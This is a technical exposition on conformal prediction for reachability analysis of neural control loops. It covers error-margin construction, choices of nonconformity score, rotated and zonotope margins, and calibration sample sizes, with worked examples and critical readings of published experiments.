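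The quadcopter calibration set is too small for the theorem to guarantee the result at ε = 0.01. With a separate quantile for each of the 12 × 50 = 600 prediction errors, each error may exceed its bound with a probability of at most 0.01/600. The required rank is then ⌈40,001 × (1 − 0.01/600)⌉ = 40,001, one more than the number of calibration trajectories, so the only valid bound is infinity. With 40,000 trajectories, the theorem gives finite bounds for failure probabilities of about 0.015 or more, which includes the paper's other quadcopter runs, at 0.02 to 0.10. The calibration sets for the other two systems are large enough.

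To illustrate how tight the regions are, Hashemi and colleagues simulated 100,000 further trajectories of the cruise control and the quadcopter and plotted their highest and lowest values inside the computed bounds. They did not report what share of these trajectories stayed inside. For Laub-Loomis, they plotted their conformal region together with one from CORA, a toolbox that computes guaranteed reachable sets from a system's equations. They gave no numbers for this comparison either, so it doesn't establish how much the regions differ in size. The regions also have different guarantees, since CORA's contains every trajectory of the model, while the conformal region contains a random trajectory with a probability of at least 99%.

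### Why the inflated region covers a new trajectory

The Minkowski sum adds the error margin to the surrogate flowpipe. For two sets A and B, this sum, written A ⊕ B, is the set of all points a + b with a in A and b in B. For example, [−2, 2] ⊕ [−0.5, 0.5] = [−2.5, 2.5].

For star sets, this sum is exact and takes almost no time to compute. The tool adds the two centres, joins the two lists of basis vectors and requires both sets' conditions to hold. If the margin allows the j-th prediction error to lie between −mⱼ and mⱼ, it is a star set centred at the origin, with one basis vector for each error.

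Let σ be a new trajectory from the initial state s₀, F(s₀) the surrogate's prediction, and e = σ − F(s₀) the prediction error. Let S be the surrogate flowpipe and E the error margin. By the coverage theorem, σ lies in the inflated region S ⊕ E with probability at least 1−ε.

1. The error e lies in E with probability at least 1−ε. By definition, E contains exactly those errors whose nonconformity score is at most the calibrated quantile, and a new score exceeds this quantile with probability at most ε.
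2. The prediction F(s₀) always lies in S. The new trajectory starts in the initial set, and S contains the predictions for all states in that set.
3. Whenever e lies in E, the trajectory σ = F(s₀) + e is the sum of a point in S and a point in E, so it lies in S ⊕ E. The probability that σ lies in the region is therefore at least the probability that e lies in the margin, which is at least 1−ε.

The last two steps are the same whether the first step uses one score per trajectory or, as in the 2023 work, separate bounds for the nK errors. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the initial state, so the surrogate may be accurate in one part of the initial set and poor in another. The proof does require the tool's enclosure to be correct, because a single prediction outside S would invalidate the second step. The theorem applies to one random trajectory at a time, so it doesn't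 imply that the region contains the loop's whole reachable set.

### Where the surplus comes from

The third step of the proof shows that a trajectory lies in the region if its error lies in the margin. The converse does not hold, because a trajectory can also lie in the region when its error is outside the margin. The region therefore often covers more than 1−ε of trajectories and is larger than it needs to be.

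The conformal step contributes very little of this surplus when each trajectory has a single score. Lindemann and colleagues give both lower and upper limits on the coverage probability. If the scores have a continuous joint distribution, the calibrated quantile bounds a new score with probability at most 1 − ε + 1/(L+1). With 40,000 calibration trajectories, the excess over 1 − ε is at most 0.0025 percentage points.

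Over-approximating the network is a larger source of surplus, because any unreachable prediction in S remains in the final region with the full margin around it. The exact method avoids this surplus, but joining flowpipes from separate networks can bring some of it back. When Hashemi and colleagues train one network per time step, they stack the resulting star sets and keep a separate list of coefficients for each, so the joined set loses the constraint that all the states in a trajectory come from the same initial state. Suppose two networks both predict the value s₀, for s₀ between −1 and 1. The possible pairs of predictions form the diagonal of a square, but the joined set is the whole square. The extra pairs matter for a requirement that compares states, such as a limit on how far the craft moves between two steps, but not for one that limits each state separately, such as a minimum height.

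The Minkowski sum makes the reachable set larger than necessary even when the surrogate flowpipe is exact, because it adds the full margin around every prediction, including those at the boundary. A trajectory leaves the enlarged set only if its prediction is close to the boundary and its error is large and directed outwards, which can be much rarer than a large error alone.

A system with one state variable and one time step shows the size of the effect. Let

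x₁ = 0.8x₀ + w,

where x₀ is uniform on [−1, 1] and the noise w is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.75x₀, and there is so much calibration data that the calibrated quantile equals the true one. The prediction error is e = 0.05x₀ + w, the sum of a uniform variable on [−0.05, 0.05] and one on [−0.1, 0.1]. Its density is constant up to ±0.05 and then falls in a straight line to zero at ±0.15. For q between 0.05 and 0.15, integrating the two tails gives

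P(|e| > q) = 50(0.15 − q)².

Setting this to 0.05 gives q = 0.118. The surrogate flowpipe is exactly [−0.75, 0.75], so the inflated region is [−0.868, 0.868].

The real next state x₁ is the sum of a uniform variable on [−0.8, 0.8] and the noise. Its density is constant up to ±0.7 and falls to zero at ±0.9. For r between 0.7 and 0.9,

P(|x₁| > r) = 3.125(0.9 − r)².

At r = 0.868 this probability is 0.0031. The region therefore covers about 99.7% of next states instead of the requested 95%, and failures are sixteen times rarer than the engineer allowed. The same formula gives 95% coverage for the interval [−0.774, 0.774], so the computed region is about 12% wider than necessary. Only runs that start within 0.04 of either end of [−1, 1] can leave the computed region.

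These numbers depend on the surrogate's slope. They also show that observed coverage is a weak test of the calibration, because a region with this much surplus can exceed 95% coverage even if its error quantile is somewhat too small.

Splitting the initial set does not remove the surplus from the sum. If every part receives the same margin, the union of the enlarged parts equals the enlarged union. An engineer can instead calibrate each part separately to make the margin narrower where the surrogate is accurate and wider where it is not, but each part then needs its own calibration trajectories.

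### Adding the margin inside the loop

The methods so far add the margin after computing the reachable set. An engineer who knows the physical system's equations can instead keep them, replace only the controller with a simpler one, and add a margin to the controller's output at every step. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Bridging Dimensions* on loops whose controllers take images as input.

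Geng and colleagues' controllers take a 64 × 64 pixel image and a velocity, and have ten or more convolutional layers. Existing tools cannot propagate a set through such a loop, partly because there is no practical formula for how thousands of pixels depend on the physical state. Geng and colleagues therefore train a small network to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. The small controller receives the physical state instead of the image and has two layers of 20 neurons. The surrogate combines this controller with the known equations of motion. Training the small controller requires images labelled with the true state, which Geng and colleagues assume are available from a test facility with extra sensors.

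Training aims to make both the imitation error and the Lipschitz constant small. At each update, the algorithm computes the direction that improves each goal. If the two directions are compatible, it moves in the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it reduces the imitation error in a direction that leaves the Lipschitz constant roughly unchanged. After training, the tool POLAR bounds the small controller with polynomials, and another tool, Flow*, handles the equations of motion.

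When the margin is added after propagation, the nonconformity score is the largest distance between the real and surrogate trajectories at any time step, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in all state variables. Geng and colleagues enlarge the reachable set at every time step by the calibrated quantile of this score. When the margin is added inside the loop, the score is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands at any time step. If its calibrated quantile is γ and the small controller's commands for the current set lie between a and b, the next reachable set contains every state that the equations allow for commands between a − γ and b + γ. The following step starts from this larger set.

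The margin inside the loop can grow over time because it allows the small controller to be wrong by γ in the same direction at every step. Suppose the state changes by the command, so that sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + uₖ, and the commands differ by up to 0.01. After 30 steps, the differences can add up to 0.3. If the real differences alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, the two trajectories are never more than 0.01 apart, and a trajectory margin of 0.01 is enough. In a loop that pulls trajectories together, old errors fade and the growth levels off. The margin inside the loop has an advantage in the first few steps because it starts from zero. The trajectory margin is equally wide at every step, even at the start, when both trajectories are in the same state.

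The two scores also have to match the set computation in different ways. A trajectory score compares the states of two complete runs. For commands, Geng and colleagues' formal definition compares what each controller outputs along its own trajectory, but the algorithm in their appendix compares what both output in the states that the image controller visits. The algorithm's version suits tools like POLAR, which track how the command depends on the state, because the relevant difference is then between the two controllers' commands in the same state.

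### Results for the two margins

Geng and colleagues tested both margins on three standard control problems. An inverted pendulum must be nearly upright after 30 steps, an underpowered car must be at the top of a hill after 60, and a cart must still be in position with its pole balanced after 20. They divided the initial sets into 64 regions for the pendulum, 72 for the car and 625 for the cart, and sampled 60 calibration trajectories in each region. With 60 scores per region, the calibrated quantile at the 95% level is the 58th smallest score. The paper reports a total of 76,800 trajectories for the cart, but 60 in each of 625 regions is only 37,500.

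For each problem, they then checked between 14,000 and 50,000 small cells of initial states, which took about six hours. A cell counted as truly safe if ten random simulations from it all reached the goal, and as verified if the enlarged reachable set at the final step lay inside the goal. They also used the same data to test a baseline that uses conformal prediction alone. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each approach verified.

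| Problem | Conformal prediction alone | Margin after propagation, one small controller | Margin after propagation, several | Margin inside the loop, one small controller | Margin inside the loop, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

"Several" means ten small controllers for the car and four for the other two problems, each responsible for part of the initial set. With several controllers, adding the margin after propagation verified the most cells in every problem or fell less than a point short. Adding it inside the loop verified far fewer on the pendulum and the car, fewer even than conformal prediction alone. It came close only on the cart, which has the shortest horizon, so the margin had the fewest steps to grow. Geng and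 colleagues attribute the poor results with one controller to command errors too large for a tight bound.

The approaches rejected safe cells far more often than they verified unsafe ones. In every test, at least 96% of the cells they verified were actually safe, and usually more than 99% were. In the pendulum plots, the region looks the same with or without the trajectory margin because the small controllers imitate the large one so closely. Most of the region's excess size must therefore come from the set computation rather than the margin.

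Geng and colleagues use the trade-off between these two sources to decide how to retrain. If the margin in some region exceeds a threshold, their procedure divides the region and trains new controllers with a lower tolerance for imitation error. If the margin is small enough but the reachable set still extends beyond the goal, it lowers the allowed Lipschitz constant.

The share of verified cells fell when Geng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the state before generating each image. On the pendulum, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the share from 79.4% to 52.7% with the margin added after propagation, and from 40.5% to 19.2% with the margin added inside the loop. In every noise test they tabulate, at least 97% of the verified cells were still truly safe.

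The conformal bound applies to one random trajectory, so it doesn't justify the theorems' conclusion that the enlarged set contains the real loop's entire reachable set with probability 1−ε. The scalar example is a counterexample, since its region covers 99.7% of next states but never contains the full reachable set [−0.9, 0.9], even with unlimited calibration data. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that a verified cell was very likely to be safe in the three problems tested.

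Both of Geng and colleagues' margins apply one worst-case value at every state and time step in a region. Two 2025 papers, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use conformal bounds that vary with the state, so a loop whose perception is accurate in some states and poor in others doesn't need the widest margin everywhere.

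## How the error score shapes the region

Each flight of the hovering quadcopter has 1,200 prediction errors, which an engineer must combine into one nonconformity score before ranking the flights. The score's formula determines the shape of the error margin, and calibration sets only its size. Any score fixed in advance gives the required coverage, so the reason to prefer one score over another is that it produces a smaller region.

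### A separate bound for each error

Let eⱼ be the j-th prediction error of a trajectory, with j running from 1 to nK. In 2023 Hashemi and colleagues gave each error its own score, |eⱼ|, and its own calibrated quantile mⱼ, at a failure probability of ε/(nK). The margin is a box centred at zero in which the j-th error lies between −mⱼ and mⱼ. The union bound shows that the whole box has the required coverage:

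P(|eⱼ| > mⱼ for at least one j) ≤ Σⱼ P(|eⱼ| > mⱼ) ≤ nK · ε/(nK) = ε.

The first inequality holds no matter how the errors depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The two sides are nearly equal if failures are rare and fall on different flights. If failures cluster on the same flights, the sum is much larger, because one failed flight counts 40 times if it breaks its bounds at 40 time steps.

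But every bound must then lie far out in the tail of its error's distribution. For the quadcopter at 99.99% coverage, each of the 1,200 bounds may fail on only one flight in 12 million, so finding them takes an enormous calibration set.

### One score for the whole trajectory

In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues replaced the separate scores with the largest scaled error,

R = maxⱼ αⱼ|eⱼ|,

where the αⱼ are positive constants. If q is the calibrated quantile of R, then R ≤ q exactly when |eⱼ| ≤ q/αⱼ for every j. The margin is still a box centred at zero, now with half-widths q/αⱼ. But a single quantile at failure probability ε covers all nK errors together, so the proof no longer needs a union bound. Each error has its own constant because a state mixes quantities such as positions and velocities, whose errors can differ greatly in size.

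How much this helps depends on how the errors move together. Take 100 errors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, a coverage level of 95% and ample calibration data. With the union bound, each error may exceed its bound with probability 0.0005, which puts the bound at 3.48 standard deviations. With the largest error as the score and independent errors, the half-width h has to satisfy

P(|e| ≤ h)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95,

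which gives h = 3.47. If all 100 errors are always equal, the largest is the same as any other, and h is the familiar 1.96. The table adds a case in between, where the errors form ten independent groups and are equal within each group.

| Dependence among the 100 errors | Half-width with the union bound | Half-width with the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| Ten groups of ten equal errors | 3.48 | 2.80 |
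| All equal | 3.48 | 1.96 |

Merging the errors into one score therefore barely reduces the width when they are independent. It reduces the width more when they are correlated, as errors within a trajectory usually are, and one score also needs a smaller calibration set. The reduction is larger when the errors have heavy tails. If they have a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly than Gaussian ones, the half-widths for 100 equal errors are 7.6 and 3.0 times the distribution's scale parameter, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.8.

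The score produces almost no excess coverage. In a test on a two-dimensional periodic system with a target of 95%, Hashemi and colleagues found that 95.05% of 300,000 new trajectories had a score within the calibrated quantile. The region is still loose because of its shape. It is a box centred at zero with sides parallel to the state axes, and the constants αⱼ fix its proportions before calibration starts.

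### Choosing the scales

Poorly proportioned scales can enlarge the region more than the union bound does. Suppose two independent Gaussian errors have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If both have the scale αⱼ = 1, the larger error almost always determines the score, and both half-widths are 19.6. The union bound takes a separate quantile for each error, so its half-widths adapt to the errors' sizes and are 2.24 and 22.4. The small error's half-width is therefore nearly nine times as large under the equal scales as under the union bound.

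A simple remedy is to divide each error by the largest one seen in training:

ωⱼ = maxᵢ |eᵢⱼ|, αⱼ = 1/ωⱼ,

where eᵢⱼ is the j-th error of training trajectory i. A score of 1 then means that some error equals its training record. Hashemi and colleagues used these scales in 2024 for a surrogate that they trained with an ordinary squared-error loss. The weakness is that one unusual trajectory can determine a scale.

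Cleaveland and colleagues choose the scales by optimisation, in a method that *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* adopts. They start from one error sₜ for each time step t and look for weights wₜ that minimise the (1−ε)-quantile of

maxₜ wₜsₜ

over a batch of trajectories. The weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make the quantile zero. They solve this as a linear complementarity program, a type of optimisation problem in which certain pairs of variables cannot both be positive.

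The constraint on the weights has a side effect. If hₜ = q/wₜ is the half-width at step t, the weights add up to 1 exactly when

q = 1 / (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_K).

Minimising q means maximising the sum of the reciprocals 1/hₜ, and the smallest half-widths hₜ contribute most to that sum. The method therefore tends to give tighter bounds at accurate steps in exchange for wider bounds at inaccurate ones.

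In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues instead trained the scales together with the surrogate, through a loss on the score's quantile. Their loss also contains the term

q · (1/α₁ + … + 1/αₙₖ),

which is the sum of the half-widths. They call it the surface area of the box, although a sum of half-widths is proportional to surface area only in two dimensions. Minimising q alone would fail here too, because training could drive every αⱼ to zero.

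This objective tends to do the opposite. It narrows the region for errors with large standard deviations, where there is the most width to remove, and widens it slightly for errors with small ones. For the two errors with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the choices compare as follows at 95% coverage.

| Choice of bounds | Half-width, small error | Half-width, large error | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
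| Largest error without scaling | 19.6 | 19.6 | 1,540 |
| Union bound | 2.24 | 22.4 | 201 |
| Scales that minimise the area | 2.24 | 22.4 | 200 |
| Weights that add up to 1, smallest quantile | 1.97 | 32 | 250 |
| Smallest sum of half-widths | 2.9 | 19.9 | 230 |

The last two results depend on the units of measurement. Expressing the large error in units ten times as large would make the two standard deviations equal, and both methods would then choose equal half-widths in the new units. This matters little for weights that only compare time steps, but more for a sum that adds metres to radians. Choosing better units, or first dividing each error by its typical size, avoids the problem.

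### Tightening the scales after training

Trained scales usually leave some slack, so Hashemi and colleagues add a correction that uses a further batch of trajectories. Let eᵢⱼ now be the j-th error of trajectory i in this batch, and Rᵢ its score under the trained scales. They look for new factors ωⱼ = 1/αⱼ with the smallest possible sum, under the condition that no score in the batch grows. This is a linear program, and it has an explicit solution:

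ωⱼ = maxᵢ |eᵢⱼ|/Rᵢ.

No factor can increase, because Rᵢ is at least αⱼ|eᵢⱼ| and so every ratio is at most the old factor 1/αⱼ. The scores in the batch don't change, because the error that determines a trajectory's score keeps its old factor.

Suppose a surrogate makes two errors per trajectory, both scales are 1, and the batch contains three trajectories with errors of (3, 1), (2, 1.2) and (4, 1). Their scores are 3, 2 and 4. Dividing the second error by the score gives 0.33, 0.6 and 0.25, so its factor falls from 1 to 0.6, the largest of these ratios. The first error's factor stays at 1. If the calibrated quantile is 4, the second half-width shrinks from 4 to 2.4 while the first stays at 4, and the box loses 40% of its area.

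Calibration can undo part of this saving, because smaller factors can only raise scores and may therefore raise the calibrated quantile. For example, a calibration trajectory with errors of (1, 0.9) scores 1 under the old factors and 1.5 under the new ones. A larger batch makes such an increase less likely but also leaves less room to shrink the factors, because a factor keeps its old value if its error determines the score of even one trajectory in the batch.

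Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction on the unstable, time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. They adjusted the 100 factors using a batch of 50,000 trajectories, which took 6.4 seconds, and then plotted the 99.99% flowpipes with and without the correction. The corrected flowpipe is visibly tighter, and the factors must be the reason because nothing else in the procedure changed. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison is a plot without widths.

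### When the union bound does as well

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* compares a union bound over time steps with the weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues. The tests cover seven control tasks, including a cart that balances a pole, a car that follows a lane and two kinds of quadcopter. Both methods use 1,000 calibration trajectories. The weighted score uses 100 of these for the weights and the other 900 for the quantile.

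The two methods mostly gave the same verified probability of safety, but the union bound gave a better one on a planar quadcopter. According to *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, the errors are of similar size at all time steps, so the best weights are nearly equal, and equal weights correspond to the union bound. This explanation is incomplete because the two methods can differ even with equal weights. If the errors at 100 time steps are all equal, using the largest error gives a half-width of 1.96 standard deviations, while the union bound requires 3.48.

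How the test measures success may explain more. A narrow margin and a wide one give the same count of safe samples if both fit between the predicted path and the nearest obstacle. Where the union bound does better, it may be because it uses a separate quantile for each step, while weights estimated from only 100 trajectories may not match how the error changes over time. The results are plots of safety probabilities without margin widths, so they don't show which score gives the smaller region.

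### Moving and turning the box

Even perfect scales leave a box that is centred at zero and aligned with the state variables. *PCA-DDReach* removes both restrictions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For each segment of the trajectory, Hashemi and colleagues collect the vectors e of signed errors on the training trajectories and compute their mean ē and covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of that matrix, which are at right angles to each other, form the columns of a matrix V. The error vector in the new coordinates is

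r = Vᵀ(e − ē),

and the score is the largest scaled coordinate over all segments,

R = maxⱼ |rⱼ|/ωⱼ,

where ωⱼ is the largest |rⱼ| in training. Undoing the transformation gives the margin. In each segment, it contains every error vector ē + Vr with |rⱼ| ≤ qωⱼ, which is a box with its centre at ē and its sides along the eigenvectors. This is again a star set, so the tool can add it to the surrogate flowpipe exactly.

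Centring the interval on the mean error helps when the surrogate is biased. If the surrogate places the quadcopter 30 centimetres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a 95% interval centred at zero has to extend 46 centimetres in each direction. An interval centred on the mean error extends only 20 centimetres in each direction, so it is less than half as wide.

Rotating the box makes it smaller when errors are correlated. For example, suppose two Gaussian errors have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their principal directions are the two diagonals, with variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The coordinates along the diagonals are independent, and there is a 95% probability that both stay within 2.24 of their own standard deviations. The rotated box therefore has half-widths of 3.12 and 0.50 and an area of about 6.2. In the axis-aligned box, both half-widths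 lie between 1.96, the value for equal errors, and 2.24, the value for independent ones. Its area is between 15.4 and 20, about two and a half to three times as large.

The turned box has a smaller area than the aligned box, but it bounds some quantities less tightly. It is long and thin, and its corners reach 2.56 along each original axis, further than the aligned box does. It therefore gives a worse result when the only requirement is to show that the quadcopter stays above a minimum height. The turned box gives a much tighter limit on the difference between the two errors, at most 0.71 compared with at least 3.9 for the aligned box.

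Hashemi and colleagues repeated their 2024 quadcopter test at the 99.99% level, again with 20,000 calibration trajectories, and plotted the old and new flowpipes for each of the twelve state variables. The new flowpipe is narrower, but the small networks and the exact set computation were new as well as the score, and they did not test these changes separately. Since the plots project the region onto single variables, where rotating a box tends to widen it, much of the improvement probably comes from the new surrogate, the exact computation and the centring. The conformal step adds little computing time, taking 2.1 seconds for the quadcopter and 142 seconds for the powertrain, which has 108,000 errors per trajectory.

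### Correlation across time

The *PCA-DDReach* experiments use segments of a single time step, so the rotation captures correlation between state variables at the same step, such as roll angle and sideways velocity at step 40. It misses correlation across steps, such as between the position errors at steps 40 and 41, so the margin for the quadcopter's trajectory is still a product of 100 separate boxes. A trajectory that is at the left edge of its box at one step and the right edge at the next counts as possible, even if the real error never changes that fast.

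Longer segments would exclude such jumps, but their covariance matrices grow quickly. A single matrix for the quadcopter's whole trajectory would have 1,200 rows and columns. The powertrain's would have almost 12 billion entries, too many to estimate well from the 10,000 training trajectories in that experiment.

*Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Functional Surrogate Models* (Gray, Gopakumar et al., 2025) avoids this problem by keeping only a few directions. Its surrogates predict whole functions, such as the solution of a partial differential equation, so one output can have a huge number of correlated components. The method uses a singular value decomposition of the surrogate's errors to find the directions that account for most of the variation. It describes each error by its coordinates in these directions, builds the prediction sets in this much smaller space, and then maps them linearly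 back to the full space.

The sets are zonotopes, which are star sets whose only condition is that every coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope's basis vectors are called its generators. A linear map turns one zonotope exactly into another, so mapping back adds no approximation. However, the result would have no thickness in the discarded directions, and real errors would almost never lie in it. Gray and colleagues therefore also bound the truncation error, the part of each error that the retained directions leave out, and enlarge the set to cover it.

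The coverage guarantee holds for any zonotope, but the region is small only if the zonotope resembles the error distribution. In *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, Gray and colleagues calibrate a nested family of zonotopes, one for each coverage level. The zonotopes all shrink towards one central point, so that point should lie where errors are common. The method covers the surrogate's error for one input and does not compute a flowpipe. Its zonotopes could serve as an error margin for a neural control loop, since a tool can add them to a surrogate flowpipe like any other star set. This margin would account for correlation across the whole trajectory.

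### Keeping the score independent of the calibration set

Engineers estimate the scales, centres and axes from data, which must be separate from the calibration set, as must the data used to choose the surrogate. Scales fitted to the calibration trajectories fit those trajectories better than the new one.

The damage can be severe. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration trajectories with 1,200 errors each and divides every error by its largest value in the calibration set. No calibration score can then exceed 1, and neither can the calibrated quantile. A new trajectory exceeds 1 as soon as one of its errors breaks the calibration set's record. For any single error, the chance of this is 1 in 1,001. If the 1,200 errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them breaks its record is

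1 − (1000/1001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The margin would cover at most 30% of new trajectories, regardless of the coverage level the engineer chose. Correlated errors would reduce this shortfall, but the rank argument would still give no guarantee.

Training trajectories are a safe source for the scales, even though errors on them tend to be smaller than on new data. If every training error is half as large, the scales are also half as large, so the calibration scores and their quantile double and the margin stays the same. The margin becomes larger than necessary only if training distorts the proportions between the errors. For the 99.99% quadcopter flowpipe, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) used separate batches of 40,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for tightening the scales and 20,000 for calibration.

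### Scores for predicted sets

A surrogate that predicts a set instead of a point has no single error to measure. Zhang and colleagues face this problem with their Transformer, which predicts zonotopes. The network represents each zonotope as a list of nine vectors, one for the centre and eight for the generators, and predicts the next list from those of the five preceding zonotopes.

Zhang and colleagues tighten the guaranteed sets used for training by shortening the sets' generators. The theory assumes a test that never rules out a reachable output, but in the experiments they rule out everything beyond a range estimated from recorded trajectories. That range can be too narrow, so a training example may omit reachable outputs, and calibration has to make up for this.

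Their score is the smallest enlargement that would have made the prediction correct. If Z is the predicted zonotope, y the observed output and B(r) a box centred at zero with all half-widths equal to r, the score is

s = the smallest r ≥ 0 for which y lies in Z ⊕ B(r).

In one dimension, a predicted interval of [2, 5] and an output of 5.4 give a score of 0.4. In more dimensions, a small linear program finds the score. Zhang and colleagues calibrate either the score at each time step separately or, for a guarantee on the whole trajectory, the largest score over all steps. They then enlarge each new prediction by a box whose half-widths equal the calibrated quantile, so the final region keeps the shape of the prediction and has the same margin in every output dimension. If the outputs had very different error sizes, this margin would be larger than necessary for some of them, because the score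 doesn't rescale the error in each output.

The score is zero for any output inside the predicted set, however close to the centre it lies. Calibration can therefore enlarge a prediction but never shrink it. With 200 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, the calibrated quantile is the 191st smallest score. If at least 191 of the observed outputs lie inside their predicted sets, this quantile is zero and the prediction doesn't change. This is true whether the sets only just contain those outputs or are ten times as wide.

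Zhang and colleagues used these numbers in their experiment, where they simulated a five-dimensional system and measured two outputs with three sensor settings. The table gives the mean width of the sets at the third predicted step.

| Sensor setting | Spread of simulated outputs | Set from the known model | Calibrated Transformer | Guaranteed set from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined subsystems | 0.219 | 0.442 | 0.729 | 6.256 |
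| Graded weights | 0.124 | 0.288 | 0.464 | 3.783 |
| Paired states | 0.151 | 0.314 | 0.487 | 3.904 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the calibrated sets are 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as those from the known model over all three predicted steps. Their figures show an improvement over the guaranteed sets by a factor of about 5 at the first step and 8 to 9 at the third, although they describe it as an order of magnitude. A standard method that first estimates a model from the data gave narrower sets than the Transformer. For two of the three sensor settings, however, the estimated model was unstable and its sets were narrower than the spread of the simulated outputs, so the sets could not have contained all the outputs.

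The calibrated sets contained every test trajectory at every step, although the target was 95%. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 test trajectories and kept those whose first five outputs lay inside the sets the network starts from. They filtered the calibration trajectories the same way. If the calibrated quantile had been clearly above zero, about one test output in twenty should have fallen outside the sets. Most likely, the Transformer's sets already contained nearly all outputs before calibration, and the quantile was zero or close to it. That would make the sets wider than a 95% guarantee requires, which is consistent with their width of about three times the spread of the simulated outputs.

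A different score could remove this excess. An engineer could scale the predicted zonotope about its centre instead of adding a box. The score would be the smallest scaling factor at which the zonotope contains the output. An output halfway to the boundary would score 0.5 instead of zero, so a quantile below 1 would shrink the prediction. Like the nested sets of Gray and colleagues, this score works well only if outputs often fall near the centre.

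## How many calibration trajectories are needed

Any score gives a valid margin if the calibration set is large enough for the calibrated quantile to exist. A larger set also makes the final region's coverage more predictable and its width less dependent on chance. Both improvements depend mainly on εL, roughly the number of calibration trajectories that score above the quantile.

### The smallest usable set

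The calibrated quantile is the score of rank ⌈(L+1)(1−ε)⌉, so it exists only if this rank is at most L. Because L is a whole number, the rounding makes no difference to the comparison, and the condition becomes (L+1)(1−ε) ≤ L, or

L ≥ (1−ε)/ε.

Lindemann and colleagues give the same bound, which requires 19 trajectories for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%. The bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions, the horizon or the size of the surrogate.

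The union bound calibrates each of the nK errors at a failure probability of ε/(nK), which raises the requirement to L ≥ nK/ε − 1 calibration trajectories.

| Coverage level | One score per trajectory | Union bound, 600 errors | Union bound, 1,200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 11,999 | 23,999 |
| 99% | 99 | 59,999 | 119,999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 5,999,999 | 11,999,999 |

Simulating 12 million trajectories would take almost 23 hours at the speed of the 2023 quadcopter simulations by Hashemi and colleagues, and storing 1,200 double-precision errors for each trajectory would take 115 gigabytes. Collecting this many trajectories is feasible with a fast simulator, but not with a slow one or with real flights.

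In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues stated that the union bound needs at least 24 million trajectories in this case, twice the number in the table. They used a formula from the 2023 paper, L ≥ (1+δ)/(1−δ), where δ = 1 − ε/(nK) is the coverage level for a single error. The formula comes from replacing the rounded rank ⌈(L+1)δ⌉ with (L+1)δ + 1, which is always larger. That many trajectories are therefore sufficient, but half as many are enough.

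They gave the minimum for their own method as 10,000 trajectories, which is correct to within one. The single score replaces 1,200 errors, so it reduces the number of trajectories needed by a factor of 1,200, not the 2,400 suggested by comparing 24 million with 10,000. They calibrated with 20,000, twice the minimum.

The published 2023 paper and Hashemi and colleagues' preprint both report 40,000 trajectories for the quadcopter run at ε = 0.01, fewer than the 59,999 that the union bound requires. The cruise control and Laub-Loomis runs met their exact minimums of 29,999 and 139,999, but not the minimums from the paper's looser formula, which are about twice as large.

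If the paper's plotted quadcopter region uses the largest calibration errors as its bounds, its guaranteed coverage is 98.5% instead of 99%. Its actual coverage may still be above 99%, because errors within a flight are correlated.

### The coverage of one particular region

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets. The coverage of a region computed from one fixed calibration set is its calibration-conditional coverage, which can be above or below 1−ε.

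Testing marginal coverage requires drawing a new calibration set for every test trajectory. Lindemann and colleagues did this 500 times for a simulated robot with noisy sensors, with a target coverage of 95%. They found coverages of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration examples. With 500 repetitions, each percentage has a standard error of about one percentage point, so all three results are consistent with the target. Testing calibration-conditional coverage instead requires keeping the same calibration set and counting how many of a large number of new trajectories the region contains.

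For continuous scores, the distribution of this coverage has a simple formula. Let F(r) be the probability that a new trajectory scores at most r. If the ℓ-th smallest calibration score serves as the quantile, the margin's coverage is the value of F at that score. Applying F to a random score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the ℓ-th smallest of L uniform random numbers. Its distribution is therefore Beta(ℓ, L+1−ℓ), which has mean ℓ/(L+1) and variance

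ℓ(L+1−ℓ) / [(L+1)²(L+2)].

This formula gives the fraction of trajectories whose error stays within the margin. The inflated region contains at least that fraction of trajectories, and often more because it is larger than necessary.

The table applies the formula to four calibration sets. The last two come from the 2024 quadcopter and Van der Pol experiments. The final column gives the coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach or exceed.

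| Calibration set and target | Score used as quantile | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of missing the target | Coverage in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 at 95% | largest | 4.8 points | 38% | at least 85.4% |
| 10,000 at 95% | 500th largest | 0.22 points | 49% | at least 94.6% |
| 20,000 at 99.99% | 2nd largest | 0.007 points | 41% | at least 99.976% |
| 30,000 at 99.99% | 3rd largest | 0.006 points | 42% | at least 99.979% |

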